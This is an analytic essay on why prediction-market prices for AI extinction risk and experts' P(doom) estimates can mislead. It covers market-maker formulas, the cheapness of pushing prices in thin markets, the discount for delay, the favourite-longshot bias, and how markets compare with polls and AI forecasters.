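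p = e<sup>y/b</sup> / (e<sup>y/b</sup> + e<sup>n/b</sup>).

Before anyone trades, y and n are both zero and the price is 50%. The sponsor chooses b, the liquidity parameter. Doubling b doubles the number of contracts someone has to buy to move the price from, say, 50% to 60%.

If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, or about 69% of b, however many people trade. With b = $100, that is $69. The limit holds because traders as a group have paid C(y, n) − b ln 2, the sponsor owes them either y or n, and C is always larger than both. For other opening prices, Hanson (2007, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*) shows that the sponsor's expected loss is at most b times the entropy of the opening price, a measure of its uncertainty. If the sponsor opens at 2% and 2% is right, the expected loss is at most $9.80, but the loss could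 reach $391 if the event happens.

Manifold uses a different formula. Its market maker holds a pool of "yes" and "no" contracts and, in a market that opens at 50%, keeps the product of the two numbers constant. The price is the share of "no" contracts in the pool. In an example from Manifold's *Maniswap*, the pool holds 3 "yes" and 2 "no", so the price is 40%. A trader spends $1, which the market maker turns into one contract of each kind and adds to the pool. It then gives the trader 2 "yes" contracts, leaving 2 "yes" and 3 "no". The product is 6 again, and the price is now 60%.

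### Cheap to push, expensive to push back

Under Hanson's formula, raising a price from p to r costs b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), and bringing it back down by buying "no" costs b × ln(r/p). Suppose a contract pays if Bengio's next estimate is above 90%, and the right price is 2%. With b = $100, someone can push the price to 10% for $8.52. A trader must put up $160.94 to bring it back to 2%, and can earn at most $8.52. The table compares this with an error of the same size in the middle of the range.

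| | 2% pushed to 10% | 50% pushed to 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the push | $8.52 | $17.44 |
| Stake needed to reverse it | $160.94 | $14.84 |
| Most the corrector can earn | $8.52 | $17.44 |
| Average earnings if the old price was right | $5.13 | $1.30 |
| Average return on the stake | 3.2% | 8.7% |

Correcting the low price earns more dollars on average, but ties up 11 times as much money, perhaps for years. A trader with only $50 to spare could bring the price down from 10% to about 6%.

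It is easy to correct the price of a small chance when it is too low. If the right price is 10% and the market shows 2%, a trader can correct it for $8.52 and expect to get back $16.95. But only patient traders with large balances are likely to correct a price that is too high, so in a thin market, a low price is more likely to be too high than too low.

Manifold's formula is just as lopsided. In a market that opened at 50% with 100 contracts of each kind in the pool, pushing the price from 2% to 10% costs 19 mana, and pushing it back costs 400.

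### Prices made by a handful of people

One of Kendiukhov's markets on Manifold, *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, shows how little money can set a price. It lists 13 answers, more than one of which can win. In April 2026, after eight traders had bet 446 mana, seven of the answers stood at exactly 28%, including xAI, NVIDIA and "open-source community". Small bets of the same size may explain the identical prices. The market had 325 mana of liquidity, or 25 per answer, and if an answer opened at 50%, 15 mana bet on "no" would bring it to 28%.

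By May the market had one more trader and another 50 mana in bets. OpenAI had doubled from 24% to 48%, three answers had fallen from 28% to 20%, and Microsoft had fallen from 20% to 15%. Five bets of 10 mana each would produce exactly these changes. One person probably doubled OpenAI's price for 10 mana, or ten cents at the 2023 exchange rate.

Kendiukhov warned in *AI doom markets* that the market was empty, "so probabilities are meaningless". A commenter pointed out that many such markets are really polls weighted by mana, since nobody could collect winnings on a "yes".

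Manifold's market on machine-learning researchers' median P(doom) could pay its winners, but it was nearly as thinly traded. In or before 2025 it stood at 20%, with ten traders and 473 mana in bets. It rose to 23% with four more traders and another 60 mana in bets.

Prices can also swing widely in somewhat busier markets. Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* asks which of five futures described by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson will come true by 2150. Trader counts and total bets can only grow, so they show the order of these prices:

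| Traders | Total bets (mana) | AI causes extinction or similar | AI has no huge impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 (by September 2024) | 2,655 | 22% | 5% |
| 51 | 3,275 | 16% | 20% |
| 55 | 3,626 | 9% | 0.7% |
| 69 (by May 2025) | 5,804 | 30% | 6% |

Manifold's price for extinction more than tripled between the last two rows, on about 2,200 mana of bets. The forecasts in Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), which runs only to 2050, were much steadier. They put the chance of extinction at 18.1% with 220 forecasters and 16.5% with 230. Metaculus combines everyone's forecast, so one newcomer can't change the result much, whereas on Manifold the last person to bet sets the price. The Manifold market's creator calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use its prices as a guide when settling it.

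More traders would not fix that. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of Manifold markets, showed 814 traders in June 2026 on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, with a price of 14%. That price is much harder to move, but a "yes" bet still can't pay anyone. A market can avoid this flaw and still attract a fair number of traders. Manifold's *If an AI system is responsible for the deaths*, on which company would be most to blame if AI kills 5,000 Americans by the end of 2027, attracted 85 traders and 6,400 mana of liquidity.

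### How long a wrong price lasts

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how prices move after an arbitrary bet. They randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups, then pushed the price up five percentage points in the first, pushed it down five in the second, and did nothing in the third. This opened a ten-point gap between the first two groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, and after 60 days it was 5.9 points in the markets that had not yet settled.

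After a week, traders had undone 17% of the push in markets with fewer traders than the median, compared with 33% in the rest. They had undone 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% in the others. The Metaculus difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 9% of the markets had a question that also appeared there (p = 0.096). It does fit Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation that traders treat the price itself as evidence. In their simulations, 11 traders who ignored the price undid about 40% of a push, and traders who believed it completely undid none.

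Many markets on existential risk are probably worse than this. The experiment left out markets that settled after 2025 and those with fewer than ten traders, which would exclude the Shear market. It also left out markets where moving the price five points would have cost more than 200 mana, which removed many with prices near 0% or 100%.

Small sums moved prices even when traders could win real money. In 110 of Manifold's sweepstakes markets, where winnings could be turned into dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Part of the effect was still visible six days later.

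### What a larger subsidy buys

A sponsor can make a price harder to move by raising the liquidity parameter b, which also pays traders more for research. Suppose a trader could learn from an afternoon of reading that a price of 20% should be 10%. With b = $100, the trader would earn $3.67 on average for correcting it. Raising that reward to $150 would require a b of about $4,100, and the sponsor could then lose up to about $2,800 if the market opens at 50%.

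Much of that money would go to whoever traded first, even if they had read nothing. If the expert said 20% last time, that trader could expect about $790 for moving the price from 50% to 20%. Bayesian Investor's *Automated market makers and liquidity* (2013) describes this happening in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. In one year, the market maker offered so much liquidity that traders earned most of its money by pushing prices in an obvious direction. The next year it offered less, and traders had little reason to refine prices once they had reached a crude estimate.

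The sponsor can open the market at 20% to avoid paying traders for the obvious move. If the price then moves to 10%, and 10% is the correct probability, the subsidy costs $150 on average, all of it paid to the trader who did the research. The sponsor still has to keep about $6,600 in reserve, in case traders become certain the event will happen and it does.

Too large a subsidy can also keep the price from moving. In *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues analyse traders who dislike risk and therefore stop buying before the price reaches their own opinion. The larger b is, the further the price is from their opinion when they stop. If b is too small, each trade moves the price a lot, and the price takes more trades to settle. A market with few traders and a large subsidy may therefore look stable only because nobody has bet enough to move the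 price.

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* is probably an example. It settles on the probability that experts in 2100 think was right, as of 2023, for an AI catastrophe before 2075. The market had a pool of about 1,000 mana, but its 17 traders had bet only 388 mana, and the price stood at 38%. If it opened at 50% with the whole pool in place, those bets could not have pushed the price below 34% even if all of them had been on "no".

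One compromise is to add liquidity as people arrive. According to Manifold's *Does a market’s liquidity increase as more people trade?*, the site puts 20 mana into a yes/no market for each new trader, up to 100 traders. Past bets alone don't add liquidity, because even if people have traded 100,000 mana, that money is locked in their contracts and can't absorb the next bet. According to *What is the liquidity pool?*, Manifold also adds subsidies gradually and no longer lets people withdraw them, because users would subsidise a market, bet in it and then take the subsidy back.

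### Bins and linked markets

The type of contract affects how much of the subsidy a well-informed trader can win. Suppose a trader knows for certain that Bengio will say 25%, and an index contract on his answer trades at 20 cents. The trader buys until the price reaches 25 cents, above which further contracts would lose money. With b = $100, this earns 74 cents on a stake of $6.45. If the question has bins instead, and the one that contains 25% trades at 20 cents, buying it up to 50 cents costs $47 and earns $92. Traders can win most of the subsidy for an index contract only if the answer is near zero or 100%, which nobody expects. A narrow range of realistic answers therefore puts bettors off, as the commenter on the market for machine-learning researchers' median complained.

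A question with several bins costs the sponsor more than a yes/no question. One market maker covering N answers can lose up to b × ln N if all the answers open at the same price, so the eight answers in the model question for Bengio would put $208 at risk instead of $69. Eight separate yes/no markets, each opening at one eighth, would put $301 at risk. Their prices also might not add up to 100%, whereas with a single market maker, buying one answer automatically lowers the prices of the others.

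Separate markets can contradict each other for a long time. A commenter on a Manifold market on human extinction noticed that its price was lower than the price of a market on extinction caused by AI, even though AI is only one possible cause. Another commenter, on Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, pointed out that it duplicated the 2150 market and questioned whether anyone would care about arbitrage in 120 years.

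Hanson's formula can also link questions. One market maker could cover every combination of "treaty" or "no treaty" with the eight answers for Bengio, and the maximum expected subsidy would be no larger than for two separate markets. A bet on Bengio's answer *given* a treaty would not change the price of "treaty". But with many linked questions, calculating the prices can take too much computing power.

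Linking won't fix a market that has almost no traders. Dudík and colleagues compare linked answers with separate markets that have the same bias from the market maker. The separate markets need between half and twice as many trades to get equally close to their final prices, so ten traders in a linked market might achieve as much as twenty in separate markets, but not as much as two hundred.

### Paying people, or using AI

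When only a few people know much about a question, a sponsor can pay them directly. Three forecasters at $150 each cost $450, far less than the $6,600 reserve in the earlier example, and the sponsor can reward accuracy with a scoring rule. Hanson recommends market makers partly because his formula for them works as a scoring rule with one participant and as a market with many. The sponsor of a question about Bengio could therefore pay three people to read his recent papers and trade first, then leave the market open to anyone who disagrees.

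AI traders lower the cost of research much further, perhaps to a few cents per forecast. An average gain of $3.67 would more than cover that, so a small subsidy may be enough. One founder told Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The owner of such a system has little reason to use it on a market where it can win at most $69, but a sponsor could run its own AI trader.

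The owner of an AI trader would still have to lock up $161, for an average gain of $5.13, to correct a low price. AI traders also make it harder to judge how many opinions a price reflects, because ten programs built on the same model may all make the same mistake. Automated programs already did much of the trading on Manifold during Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment.

### Checking whether a price means anything

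Someone who comes across a market on an expert's estimate can check most of the following in a few minutes.

1. Can both sides collect? If "yes" pays only after extinction, the price is a poll, even with 814 traders.
2. What would it cost to move the price by five points? Manifold shows how far a bet would move the price before anyone places it. If a few dollars would be enough, the price may be one person's opinion.
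3. What would someone earn by correcting it? For a price below about 10%, compare the possible gain with the stake, because a return of a few percent will attract hardly anyone.
4. Has the price moved away from where it opened? Several answers at the same price, or a pool larger than all the bets, suggest that it mostly reflects the market's starting point.
5. Who has traded recently? A large total from two years ago does nothing to correct today's price. With fewer than about 20 traders, one mistaken bet can last for months.
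6. Did the last big move follow any news? If the expert said nothing new and no relevant research came out, look for a single large bet.
7. Do related prices agree? Exclusive answers should add up to 100%, a higher threshold should never cost more than a lower one, and a large gap from a Metaculus forecast on the same question needs an explanation.

If a market passes the first check but fails several others, the expert's last public statement is probably a better forecast than the price. In the Bengio market, the individual bets would show whether several people expected his estimate to double or only one did.

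## Correcting a price for delay and for overpriced long shots

Even in a busy market, a wrong price can last for years if correcting it earns less than a savings account. Gamblers also tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes. Both problems usually make small probabilities look larger than they are, so anyone who estimates the risk of a catastrophe from a market price needs to know roughly how much to subtract.

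### Prices that nobody profits from correcting

Suppose a contract has a true probability π of paying $1 in T years, and traders could earn a return of r a year elsewhere. Someone who buys "yes" at a price p and holds it to settlement gets π on average. The same money would have grown to p(1 + r)^T elsewhere, so buying makes sense only if p is below π/(1 + r)^T. A "no" contract costs 1 − p and pays 1 − π on average, so it makes sense only if (1 − p)(1 + r)^T is less than 1 − π. Nobody who holds to settlement can therefore profit by correcting a price in the range

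π/(1 + r)^T ≤ p ≤ 1 − (1 − π)/(1 + r)^T.

The table shows this range for a contract with a true probability of 1%, when traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere.

| Years to settlement | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.78% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.61% | 39% |

The width of the range is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T, whatever the true probability. When r is 5%, the range is about 5 percentage points wide for one year and 39 for ten. Almost all of it lies above the true probability for a long shot and below it for a near-certainty. The middle of the range is always closer to 50% than the true probability is. Traders who dislike risk would not trade across an even wider range of prices.

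Someone who sees only the price can solve the formula for the range of possible true probabilities, which runs from 1 − (1 − p)(1 + r)^T to p(1 + r)^T. A price of 10% is compatible with a true probability of 5.5% to 10.5% one year before settlement, and of zero to 16% ten years before.

The same formulas work for an index contract on an expert's estimate if π stands for the answer traders expect on average. If such a contract on Bengio's next P(doom) traded at 40 cents and settled in a year, traders could be expecting anything from 37% to 42%, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But Manifold's Bengio market has no deadline, and a five-year wait would widen the range to 23–51%. On Manifold, r is the return in mana a trader could earn on quicker markets, which may be far more than 5% for a good trader.

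Direct markets on extinction take much longer to resolve. Manifold's market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% in June 2026. Someone who bet "no" at that price and held the bet to the end would earn about 0.2% a year if they won. A trader who required a return of 5% a year would have no reason to correct any price below 97%, even if they were certain that humanity would survive.

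### Betting against the Second Coming

Polymarket's contracts on the return of Jesus Christ nearly isolate the discount for delay, since few traders can seriously expect "yes" to pay. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give the example of the 2025 contract, on which "no" cost about 96 cents for months and so would return about 4.2% by the end of the year. According to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), people put about $3.3 million on the contract, mostly on "no". The 5.5% is the annualised return for people who bought "no" when "yes" peaked in the spring.

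The contract for 2026 pays holders of "yes" if the Second Coming occurs by 31 December. CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* showed it at 2.1% on 12 June. With 202 days left, buying "no" at 97.9 cents would earn 3.9% a year. A US Treasury bill paid about 4%, so 2.1% is roughly the price we would expect if traders gave the Second Coming no chance.

A delay makes "yes" more expensive, even though "yes" buyers have to wait too, because the two prices have to add up to about a dollar. As Polymarket's *Positions Tokens* explains, traders can turn a dollar into one "yes" and one "no" contract, or turn the pair back into a dollar at any time. If "no" sells for 97.9 cents because its owner has to wait, "yes" has to sell for about 2.1 cents.

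Heavy trading did not remove the gap. The contract's trading volume was $45 million in March, according to Fortune's *Betting on 5 minute swings on bitcoin price* (2026), and had passed $70 million by December, according to Parry's *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* (2026). Volume counts the same contract again each time someone resells it. On 12 June, when CryptoSlate showed a volume of $63.7 million, the contracts still open were worth only $1.8 million.

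It is harder to explain why anyone buys "yes". Parry cites the theory that these buyers expect holders of "no" to need their cash back. If someone buys "yes" at 3 cents, and in the autumn an owner of "no" sells at 95 cents to free up cash for a better bet on an election, "yes" is now worth 5 cents. Its owner can sell at a profit even though both traders know it will never pay out. In the 2024 US election, the market's implied chance of Kamala Harris winning Kentucky rose in a similar way, from about 0.3% in late October to about 1.5% on election day, when traders wanted cash for closer contests.

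A different explanation better fits the rise in the price of "yes" from under 2% to about 4% in February 2026. Polymarket had opened a second contract on whether the first would trade above 5% by 17 February, which gave people who bet "yes" on the second a reason to push up the price of the first. Selling "yes" at 4% would have earned only about 4.8% a year for the rest of 2026, so other traders had little incentive to push the price back down.

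Parry wonders why Polymarket doesn't replace the question with "This bet will resolve Jan 1st 2027". A contract that is certain to pay would indeed be useful, because readers could use it to remove the delay from other prices. If the certain contract traded at 96 cents and a long shot with the same settlement date at 6 cents, the long shot's probability would be about

1 − 0.94/0.96 = 2.1%.

"No" on the Second Coming can stand in for the certain contract. The method assumes that the same kind of trader sets both prices and that the platform pays the same interest on both contracts.

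### How much the delay matters

Gebele and Matthes estimated the cost of waiting from Polymarket contracts that were nearly certain to pay. They modeled a contract's price as the probability that it pays, multiplied by a discount for the delay. To find the discount, they took contracts where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven straight days, dropped those that later reversed sharply, and looked at the highest prices for each length of wait. The implied return averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they defined the highest prices.

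They then checked whether the discount could explain why long-range prices look too cautious. Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, the gap between average payout and average price grew by about 1.7 cents for every 100 days of waiting. Correcting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of that growth. The results were similar when they estimated the discount on one set of events and applied it to others.

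This is good evidence that delay lowers the price of near-certainties, but it probably overstates the effect. A contract with a year to run has more time to reverse than one with a week, so dropping the reversals makes long-range favourites look more underpriced than they were. Gebele and Matthes also acknowledge that any doubt left in the "nearly certain" prices inflates their estimated returns. The correction did little for overall accuracy. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, it improved the Brier score by only 0.6%, because most of the error came from events that were hard to predict.

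An experiment with AI traders found a much smaller effect on prices. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, had language models trade contracts whose true probabilities the experimenter knew. The traders got the same information whether settlement was four days or two years away. The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points to the pricing error, but it reduced the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 75% to 17%.

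Language models may imitate a real market poorly because, unlike some human traders, they don't buy long shots for enjoyment. Still, the drop in participation is a problem for markets on experts' estimates, which often have only about ten traders to begin with.

### Paying traders to wait

A platform can narrow the range of uncorrected prices by paying interest on open bets. If the interest rate is i and a trader reinvests the interest in the same contract, the number of contracts held grows by a factor of (1 + i)^T whatever happens to the price, so (1 + r)/(1 + i) replaces 1 + r in the formulas. With a true probability of 1%, a return of 5% elsewhere and 4% interest, the highest uncorrected price for a contract that resolves in ten years falls from 39% to about 10%. If a trader's best alternative also pays 4%, the trader has a reason to correct any error.

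Kalshi pays close to that. In October 2024 it began paying 4.05% on both cash and open positions, as it announced in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. By December 2026 it had lowered the rate to 3.5%. At that rate, the highest uncorrected price in the ten-year example is 14%. Only US users with an average balance of at least $250 qualify for the interest. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage that also offers event contracts, advertised 3.13% in July 2026.

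Polymarket pays 4% interest only in markets it selects, which it says is to "keep long-term pricing accurate". Its documentation lists 13 eligible events, mostly elections and the departures of national leaders, plus a ceasefire in Ukraine. Neither the Second Coming nor any catastrophe is on the list. Gebele and Matthes warn that paying interest on selected markets could make the others worse. A trader can collect 4% without taking a side by holding both "yes" and "no" in an eligible market, and may then demand a higher return before betting anywhere else. Gebele and Matthes did not yet see this clearly in the data.

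Interest on a bet is also less dependable than interest on a bond, because both platforms calculate it on the current value of the contracts, not on what the trader paid. In Maresca's example, someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents earns interest on $250 instead of $500 once the price falls to 25 cents. Even so, interest on positions removed about 83% of the effect of delay on accuracy in the simulated markets and raised the share of wealth that traders invested from 17% to 62%.

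Loans are an alternative, and Manifold has experimented with lending traders mana against their open bets. If a site immediately lent back 80% of every stake without interest, traders would have only a fifth of their stake tied up. The highest uncorrected price in the ten-year example would then be 12%, almost as good as with 4% interest. But traders who lose still owe the loan and may have spent it, which is a smaller problem with play money than with dollars.

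For a question with bins, linking the answers also reduces the distortion from delay. Suppose that seven of the eight possible answers to the model question for Bengio look very unlikely. A trader who bets against all seven is certain to get at least $6, because at most one of them can win. On some of its questions with exclusive answers, Polymarket lets traders convert such a set of bets right away into $6 plus a "yes" on the eighth answer, so only the last dollar has to wait for settlement. If traders need a 5% return and settlement is a year away, the delay can add 4.8 cents to the price of a single unlikely answer in a separate market. With conversion, those 4.8 cents are spread across the seven answers, or about 0.7 cents each. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts did trade closer to a dollar when traders could convert them, and closer still when the question had more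 answers.

### The favourite-longshot bias

The favourite-longshot bias is the tendency for unlikely outcomes to be overpriced and likely ones underpriced. At racetracks, for example, bets on outsiders have long lost more per dollar than bets on favourites. In *Do prediction markets produce well-calibrated probability forecasts?* (2013), Page and Clemen looked for the bias in more than 500,000 transactions across 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to settlement, but further from settlement, unlikely events were overpriced and likely ones underpriced, by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points on Maresca's reading.

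Page and Clemen blamed the delay, because traders whose beliefs are close to the price stay out when they have to wait for their money, and more of them stay out on the side that costs more. Antweiler, an economist who modelled the problem in 2012, compared the returns on each side. If the right price is 20 cents, someone who buys "yes" at 18 cents gains 11% on average, while someone who buys "no" when "yes" costs 22 cents gains less than 3%. Both traders are correcting a two-cent error, but a long wait would put off only the second.

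Le has since measured the bias with far more data, 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The method compares the odds implied by a price p with the odds that the event really happens. If P is the actual frequency, then

P/(1 − P) = e^a × (p/(1 − p))^b.

The intercept a measures a general lean toward "yes" or "no", and b is the calibration slope. When a is zero, a slope of 1 means prices match frequencies. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, which is the favourite-longshot bias, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. On Kalshi, the average slope is 0.99 in the last hour before settlement and 1.32 more than a month before it.

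For political contracts more than a month from settlement, Le's slope is 1.73. A price of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and raising these to the power of 1.73 gives odds of about 1 to 45, or 2.2%. The correction depends heavily on the subject. The table applies each of Le's slopes for contracts this far from settlement, without the intercept.

| Subject | Slope | What a 10% price becomes |
|---|---|---|
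| Sports | 1.74 | 2.1% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 2.2% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 4.7% |
| Crypto | 1.36 | 4.8% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 6.7% |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 10.8% |

It is not obvious which row a contract on Bengio's next P(doom) belongs in. A price of 10% should be corrected to 2% if the contract resembles a political one, but is about right if it resembles a contract on what a celebrity will do next.

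There is also no good reason to apply the political slope to a market on extinction. Le's categories do not include catastrophes, and Le excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where many contracts on catastrophes trade. The data run from 2021 to 2025 and include only contracts that settled, so none lasted for decades. The slopes are also uncertain. Many trades concern the same event, and once Le allows for this, roughly half of the variation between slopes is noise. The 2% therefore only illustrates how large the correction could be.

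### Whether delay is the whole explanation

Correcting for both would subtract the same error twice if delay caused all of the bias, but in politics it clearly doesn't. Kalshi's political slope is 1.83 between two days and a week before settlement, when a 5% yearly return is worth less than a tenth of a cent on the dollar. Le suggests that traders with strong and opposing political convictions may keep prices near the middle. Larger trades do not seem to reduce the bias. Large political trades on Kalshi had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for single-contract trades, though the difference was not reliable on Polymarket. The bias can also run the other way. In the last hour of weather markets, the slope is 0.69, so an event priced at 10% happens about 18% of the time.

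Another large study suggests that long shots may hardly be overpriced at all, depending on how one counts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it to settlement:

| How they averaged | Bought below 10 cents |
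|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Suppose one event has a single long shot that returns 50% and another has nine long shots that lose 20% each. The average return is −13% across the ten contracts but +15% across the two events. On Polymarket, long shots did worse in events with many contracts and in events where people spent the most on them. The loss of 19.3% is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

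Bets on long shots lost money in politics and crypto whether Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted by dollar or by contract. In sports they made money both ways, which is hard to reconcile with Le's slope of 1.74 for sports contracts far from resolution. This may be because most bets on a match are probably placed within a few days of it, when Le's sports slopes are close to 1.

Losses on long shots were no smaller in events where traders can share collateral between mutually exclusive answers, which frees up some of their money. This is evidence against delay as the main cause of the losses. It doesn't contradict Gebele and Matthes, who studied contracts with weeks or months to run. Two thirds of the purchases in the larger study were in crypto, where Fortune describes bets on the price of Bitcoin that settle every five minutes. Waiting costs nothing on bets that short, so people must be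 overpaying for some other reason.

### Which way each error pushes

The errors point in different directions for extinction and for experts' estimates. The table assumes that the true probability, or the answer traders expect, is below 50%.

| Source of error | Direct market on extinction | Market on an expert's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Money is worthless after extinction | Down, toward zero | Down, because the price leaves out catastrophes before settlement |
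| Delay | Up, with almost no limit for a contract that runs to 2100 | Up, usually by a few points at most if it settles within a year |
| Demand for long shots | Up | Up for unlikely bins and high thresholds; untested for index contracts |
| Low prices are cheap to push up in a thin market | Up | Up for unlikely bins and high thresholds |
| The expert shades the number | None | The same way as the shading |
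| The expert gives a number only when alarmed | None | Up |

In a direct market, the effects in the first two rows push the price in opposite directions, so it can settle almost anywhere, and no formula can recover a probability from it.

A market on an estimate is easier to correct. Suppose the top bin in the model question for Bengio, 63% or more, trades at 5 cents a year before settlement. Delay accounts for up to 4.8 cents of that if the bin is a separate market, but perhaps 0.7 cents if the answers are linked, so that traders can convert bets against several of them into cash. If buyers lost an average of 19 cents per dollar at every price below 10 cents, a 5-cent contract would pay out about 4% of the time. Le's political slope would give 0.6%, but it comes from a different kind of question, and 5 cents is at the edge of the data's range. If the answers are linked, 4% seems a more sensible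 reading than 0.6%.

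## How accurate these forecasts are

All of these corrections are meant to recover what traders expect an expert to say. Settled markets can be used to test those expectations, but testing the expert's own view of the risk requires indirect evidence, such as forecasts of nearer events.

### Whether traders predict the experts

Almost no markets on a stated P(doom) have settled. The closest thing to a result comes from the 2025 Manifold market on AI researchers' average estimate. Its forecast was 20% in April 2025. The market's creator later announced on Manifold that the survey at ICLR had found a mean of 18.7%, so the forecast was 1.3 percentage points too high. A forecast that repeated the 14% mean from the 2022 survey of researchers would have been 4.7 points too low.

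Luck probably explains a good part of this. If researchers' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of 21 answers varies by about 20/√21 = 4.4 points from one sample to the next, so nobody could reliably come within 1.3 points. The result also depended on the market creator's late decision to use the mean instead of the median, which was only 10%.

The same 21 people's answers could also settle Manifold's market on machine-learning researchers' median estimate. That market uses the latest survey at a major AI conference by June 2025, and its expected answer was 23%. Its rules give NeurIPS and ICML as examples of major conferences. If ICLR also counts, the 21 people's median applies and traders were off by 13 points.

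A market can also be accurate without showing any skill. A Manifold market with seven traders put Joern's own P(doom) at the start of 2025 at 95%. Joern had given a figure of about 98% a year earlier, so anyone could have come close by copying it. The markets on better-known people had not resolved by the autumn of 2025. Manifold still listed the one on Bengio as open in September. Its market on ten people could not resolve until superintelligence looked less than a year away, and that had not happened by October.

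A useful record would need dozens of settled markets. If the differences between prices and experts' figures have a standard deviation of ten points, sixteen settled index contracts would be enough to estimate the average bias to within about five points, and a hundred would be enough to estimate it to within two. Each yes/no contract provides less information, so it would take about 140 of them, all priced at 20 cents, to tell fairly reliably whether they pay out 20% or 30% of the time.

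Two larger forecasts of what experts will say can be checked in 2030. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants forecast whether Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute launched in 2025, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that a scenario of "rapid" progress best matched the state of AI. The institute's researchers first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, confusing a forecast of a vote with a forecast of the event. They changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

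### Trading or just asking

A sponsor who wants to know what Bengio will say next could ask a group of forecasters instead of running a market. The best direct comparison of the two methods is *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019). It used 535 volunteers whom a forecasting tournament had randomly assigned to a market on world events. The volunteers had to state how likely they thought an event was before each order, so the study collected prices and stated beliefs from the same people at the same moment. It covered 113 questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days.

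The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. Dana and colleagues add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so answering 50% every time scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent fifth of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on people who had been accurate | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed toward 0 or 100% | 0.210 |
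| Market prices | 0.227 |
| Average of prices and the best version of beliefs | 0.210 |

A plain poll did clearly worse than the market. The processed version of the poll did slightly better than the market, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.15). It is about the same as assigning the correct answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%. The average of market prices and the volunteers' stated beliefs beat prices alone on 85% of the questions, a result much harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.004). The stated beliefs therefore contained information that the volunteers' trades had not added to the prices.

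Prices did best shortly before settlement, when the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was small. According to Dana and colleagues' regression, if that gap is ten cents, stated beliefs are more accurate than prices when settlement is more than about a month and a half away. A market with ten people trading on what Bengio might say next year is well within the range where asking people for their estimates works better.

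However, the volunteers had seen the market price before they stated their beliefs, so the experiment does not show that asking people for their beliefs would work as well without a market. The volunteers were also keen and well educated, and they had no reason to mislead anyone. Outsiders who forecast Bengio's next estimate probably have no reason to mislead anyone either, even if Bengio does.

Two of the three improvements to the poll relied on past outcomes. The researchers needed them to learn who had been accurate, and to decide how far to push the average toward the extremes. Their formula turns an average p into

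p²/(p² + (1 − p)²),

so 70% becomes 84%. The exponent of 2 came from an earlier year of the tournament. If someone applied the same formula to a 3% risk of extinction, the answer would be 0.1%, and no record of past extinctions could show whether that was an improvement. Someone forecasting experts' statements can tune such a formula as results come in. For extinction itself, only the preference for recent answers carries over safely, and with that step alone the poll still lost to the market.

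### AI forecasters

Two ongoing tests track how well AI models forecast, and by May 2026 the models were nearing the accuracy of Metaculus' community forecast. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) test models on 1,000 automatically generated questions and keep replacing them, since a model may have read the answers to old ones. Metaculus runs a tournament with quarterly prizes that compares AI systems with its human forecasters, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Both tests measure how well AI predicts events in the near future, but predicting a named expert's opinion may be a different skill.

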